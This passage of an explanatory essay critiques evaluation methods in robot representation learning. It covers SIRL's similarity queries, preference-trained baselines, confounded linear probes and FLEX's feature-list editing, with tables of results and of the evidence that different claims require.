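The more serious problem is that preferences reveal little about features a person is ignoring at the time. If someone cares only about keeping the mug high, an embedding that contains only height predicts their held-out preferences as accurately as one that also contains distance from the laptop. This problem motivated similarity queries.

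One remedy is to learn from people who want different things. When the reward is a weighted sum, one person's answers reveal at most one combination of the features. The favourite mug's owner reveals −0.25 × height + 0.5 × distance, and the cook reveals 0.5 × height + 0.25 × distance. Together these determine both features, as two equations determine two unknowns. Four features would need at least four sufficiently different preferences.

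### Preference training that was worse than none

Bobu and colleagues tested this remedy in SIRL's simulations, which used the simulated arm and a simpler world, a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. In each, the simulated people cared about four features. They compared SIRL with embeddings trained on the preferences of 10 people, of 50 people, and of one ideal person who weighted all four features equally. They also compared it with two embeddings that used no human answers, one from a variational autoencoder and one from an untrained network with random weights.

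Every method that used human answers got the same number of them, up to 1,000. At that limit, 10 people give 100 answers each, while 50 people give only 20 each. In the grid world, the embedding trained on 10 people's preferences predicted the features better than the one trained on 50 people's, which did worse than the random network. More people add variety, but when the number of answers is fixed, there is less information about each person's preferences. Similarity queries avoid this trade-off because the answers don't depend on any one reward.

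The researchers then tested how well each embedding helped a robot learn 20 new rewards, using 10 to 190 preference answers per reward. As mentioned earlier, the random network often beat the embeddings trained on preferences in this test.

For feature prediction, Bobu and colleagues froze every embedding. For learning new rewards, they used each method in the form that worked best, so they froze SIRL's embedding and let the others keep changing. A random network that keeps changing is learning from scratch. The result therefore means that training first on other people's preferences was often worse than no prior training, not that a random embedding represents the task well.

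It also shows why a baseline needs care. A method can beat preference-trained embeddings and still be worse than doing nothing. SIRL passed the stricter test, because with 1,000 answers it beat the random network too. But even that shows an improvement, not alignment. In the user study, SIRL's feature prediction error was about half that of a random embedding. Suppose that guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.08. Halving the error could then mean:

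| Error with random embedding | Error with SIRL | Variance explained by random embedding | Variance explained by SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 75% | 88% |

Reporting the share of variance explained would let readers tell these cases apart. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that SIRL's representations are not perfectly aligned with the features that matter and "are just better aligned".

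In the user study, SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both height and distance than for all ten participants. The researchers suggest that the embedding may have entangled the two features, which would make it harder to learn a preference about only one. With so few people, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When a linear model predicts the wrong thing well

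A linear model can predict a feature that the embedding doesn't contain if the embedding contains a correlated one. Suppose a robot arm's elbow usually rises when the mug does, so that their heights have a correlation of 0.95 in the recorded trajectories. A linear model could then explain about 90% (0.95²) of the variance in the mug's height from an embedding that stores only the elbow's height.

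The mistake shows up only when the correlation changes. The table gives the same linear model's error on three sets of test trajectories, as a multiple of the error from guessing the average. It assumes both heights vary as much as before.

| Correlation between elbow and mug in the test | Error relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.90 |

When the correlation between the two heights is 0.5, the model is hardly better than guessing, and when they are unrelated, it is nearly twice as bad as guessing. Testing on held-out trajectories doesn't reveal this if they come from the same source as the training trajectories, because the heights are then equally correlated in both. Bobu and colleagues drew their training and test trajectories from a single set, so their test couldn't rule out that the model had substituted one height for the other.

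Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same problem in vision research. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture tend to go together, so a network that relies on texture can seem to recognise objects the way people do. The choice of data can also change what part of a network appears to represent. In the language model BERT, some neurons seemed to encode song titles in one data set and dates of historical events in another.

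The number of values in the embedding also affects how well a linear model fits. With 1,000 inputs, the model can fit 500 trajectories perfectly even if the inputs are noise, and the error would show only on new trajectories. This is a minor concern for SIRL, whose embedding has six values.

Even a correct prediction shows only that the information is present. The network that computes the reward may not use it.

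### Telling people what to notice

SIRL's participants heard about height and distance from the laptop before they answered any queries. Their answers therefore show that people can apply two features just explained to them. It is unclear whether they would have noticed the mug's height unprompted.

This is what Bobu and colleagues meant when they conceded that they had almost "engineered" their participants' representation. Testing the embedding on a person left out of its training doesn't solve the problem, because that person heard the same explanation.

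In the study's defence, people may not have a fixed representation that an explanation could spoil. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the brain's responses to the same thing change with attention, context and repetition. At home, someone saying "mind the laptop" might also change what everyone else in the kitchen notices. A robot that learns what people attend to after a short explanation has learned something true about those people in that situation. The study supports this narrower claim, but it doesn't show that similarity queries can discover features nobody mentioned.

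Bobu and colleagues propose a later study of people who already know their robot and have their own tasks for it. An easier test would vary what participants are told about the features. One group could hear about height and distance, another about tilt and speed, and a third about no features at all. The researchers would train a separate embedding for each group and try to predict all four features from each embedding. If each of the first two embeddings mainly contained the features its group had heard about, people's answers to the queries would reflect the instructions. If the third group's embedding also contained height, people would seem to notice height without being told about it.

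Researchers can also get the features from participants. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study by Hebart and colleagues (2020) in which people made 1.46 million judgements of which object in a set of three was the odd one out, covering 1,854 kinds of object. A program derived 49 interpretable dimensions from these judgements, none of which the researchers had chosen in advance. Few robot studies could collect that many judgements, which is over 1,000 times the number SIRL's participants gave. They could instead ask participants afterwards what they had based their answers on, then test whether the embedding contains those features. Some participants would name features that are missing from the robot's input, which training could not add. For example, if people mention motor noise but the input contains only positions and rotations, the embedding can at best contain something correlated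 with noise.

### Queries on which two embeddings disagree

To find out whether an embedding contains the height of the mug or of the elbow, researchers need movements in which one is high and the other is low. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend combining natural examples with controlled ones like these, and also testing on whole categories left out of training.

Researchers can find the most useful test cases by searching for stimuli on which two candidate models disagree as much as possible. Suppose two embeddings give the same answer to 95% of random similarity queries. Of 100 random queries, only about five would help to decide between them. If the researchers instead ask people 100 queries on which the embeddings disagree, every answer helps. The answers show which embedding is closer to people's judgements in the disputed cases, but the study still needs some random queries to measure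 how good each embedding is overall.

### New situations and FLEX's five stages

Muttenthaler and colleagues note that systems with similar representations can produce different outputs, and that systems with different representations can produce matching ones. If one robot measures its distance from laptops and another measures its distance from all electronics, they will carry coffee in the same way until someone puts a phone on the table. Tests in new situations are therefore more informative about a robot's representation than further tests in the old one.

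The results can also help check whether aligning a robot's representation with a person's is useful. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that models with very high or very low alignment with people learned new tasks from few examples better than models in between. A robot may also know something useful that a person doesn't. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot can see a tool that is hidden from the person, and it would be better for the robot to explain what it sees than to copy the person's view.

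One kind of transfer test changes the robot. Tian and colleagues trained a visual representation on videos of one robot body and used it, with good results, to teach a robot with a different body. This makes it less likely that the representation depends on how one arm looks. However, the preferences came from a simulated person.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a more systematic test, in simulation, of FLEX, the system that edits a robot's list of features in response to typed corrections. The test used five-stage sequences for three tasks. In the first task, an arm had to carry a full cup of coffee away from a laptop and a phone, while a wooden bowl on the table was irrelevant. The second task involved a lit candle and flammable objects, and the third a bowling ball and fragile ones. At each stage, the robot received a correction and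 updated the feature list it had at the end of the previous stage. The objects on the table then changed, which could expose a mistake that had made no difference before.

After each stage, the researchers tested the robot's current features on all five stages. This gives 25 combinations:

| Stage used for the test | Combinations | What a low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The stage the robot has just learned from | 5 | The correction didn't work |
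| An earlier stage | 10 | The robot has lost something it knew |
| A later stage | 10 | The features don't carry over to new situations |

FLEX learned the correct reward after one or two corrections and kept a high normalised reward on all five stages. The competing systems needed more corrections, and their performance fell as corrections accumulated because they collected irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest stage. Testing only on the latest stage would have hidden much of this difference.

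The researchers designed the stages so that a robot would at some point need to add a feature, broaden one and remove one. FLEX can do all three, while two of the competing methods can each do only one, so the size of FLEX's advantage partly reflects the study's design.

In a further test, the researchers combined corrections that participants had typed in the user study with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. FLEX again learned the correct reward by the end of the sequence, which shows that it can learn from corrections as real people phrase them. But the researchers had chosen the preferences, so the test doesn't show that the final features matched what the participants would have cared about at home.

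### Changing the representation to see what follows

The most direct way to show that a robot uses a feature is to change that feature and watch how the robot behaves. FLEX makes this easy because its representation is a list that researchers can read. In another set of simulations, the researchers gave the robot a faulty list and a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove". Each system edited the list, and a program then used the edited features to learn a reward from demonstrations. The table shows the average normalised reward for five of the seven kinds of fault. The removal system began with a long list of possible features and deleted the ones it judged irrelevant.

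| What the list needed | Adding only | Removing only | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An irrelevant feature removed | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A narrow feature broadened | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| One feature added and one removed | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| All three edits | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The features in the robot's representation affect its behaviour. A robot that avoids only the stove, when it should avoid every source of heat, can move too close to a hot kettle.

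But the scores don't reliably show which features are on the list. If the system that only adds features works as intended, it should end up with the same three features in the second and fourth rows: distances to the goal, the stove and the fridge. It scored 0.95 in the second row and 0.59 in the fourth. The lower score could mean that it added the wrong feature or that the irrelevant feature did more harm there, and the score alone doesn't show which.

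A high average reward does not rule out errors in the robot's representation. When the researchers tested each kind of edit separately on 105 new trials, adding went wrong in 8.6%, broadening in 5.7% and removing in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one run in six would contain at least one error. Yet FLEX's average reward was at least 0.99 for six of the seven kinds of fault. Either later edits repaired earlier ones, or some wrong lists still produced good behaviour.

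An embedding is harder to edit because its numbers aren't labelled. Researchers could find the direction a linear model uses to predict height from the embedding, then shift a trajectory's embedding along it by the equivalent of 1 dm. The cook's learned reward should rise by 0.5, and the owner's should fall by 0.25. If neither changes, the reward doesn't use that information, however well the linear model predicts height. SIRL's user study did not include this test, which would be easy to add because it needs no new participants.

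This test has two weaknesses. The new position may not correspond to any movement the arm could make, in which case the network's output there may mean little. And if the embedding stores the elbow's height instead of the mug's, moving along the same direction will still change the reward, so the test can't detect the error. It should therefore be combined with real movements in which the mug and elbow vary separately. If people's preferences follow the mug in those movements while the learned reward follows the elbow, the robot is using the wrong feature.

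The evidence a study needs depends on which claim it makes:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can predict this person's choices in this task | Accuracy on separate, randomly drawn queries, compared with the noise ceiling | Accuracy on queries the robot chose |
| The embedding contains the mug's height | Accurate linear prediction on movements in which height varies independently of related quantities | A low error on trajectories from the training source |
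| The embedding contains what people notice | The same test for features that participants named without prompting | Prediction of features the researchers had explained |
| The robot judges likeness as people do | Agreement on new triplets, including ones on which competing embeddings disagree, compared with how far people agree with each other | A lower error than a random embedding |
| The representation works for other people | Tests on people left out of training who heard no explanation of the features | Tests on left-out people who heard the same explanation |
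| The representation works for other tasks | Faster learning of new preferences in new scenes than a network that learns from scratch | High accuracy on the original task |
| The robot uses height as people do | Changes in height alter the learned reward in the direction and by the amount that people's answers imply | Accurate linear prediction of height |
| The robot's representation is the same as a person's | No set of answers can establish this, because different representations can produce the same answers | All of the above |
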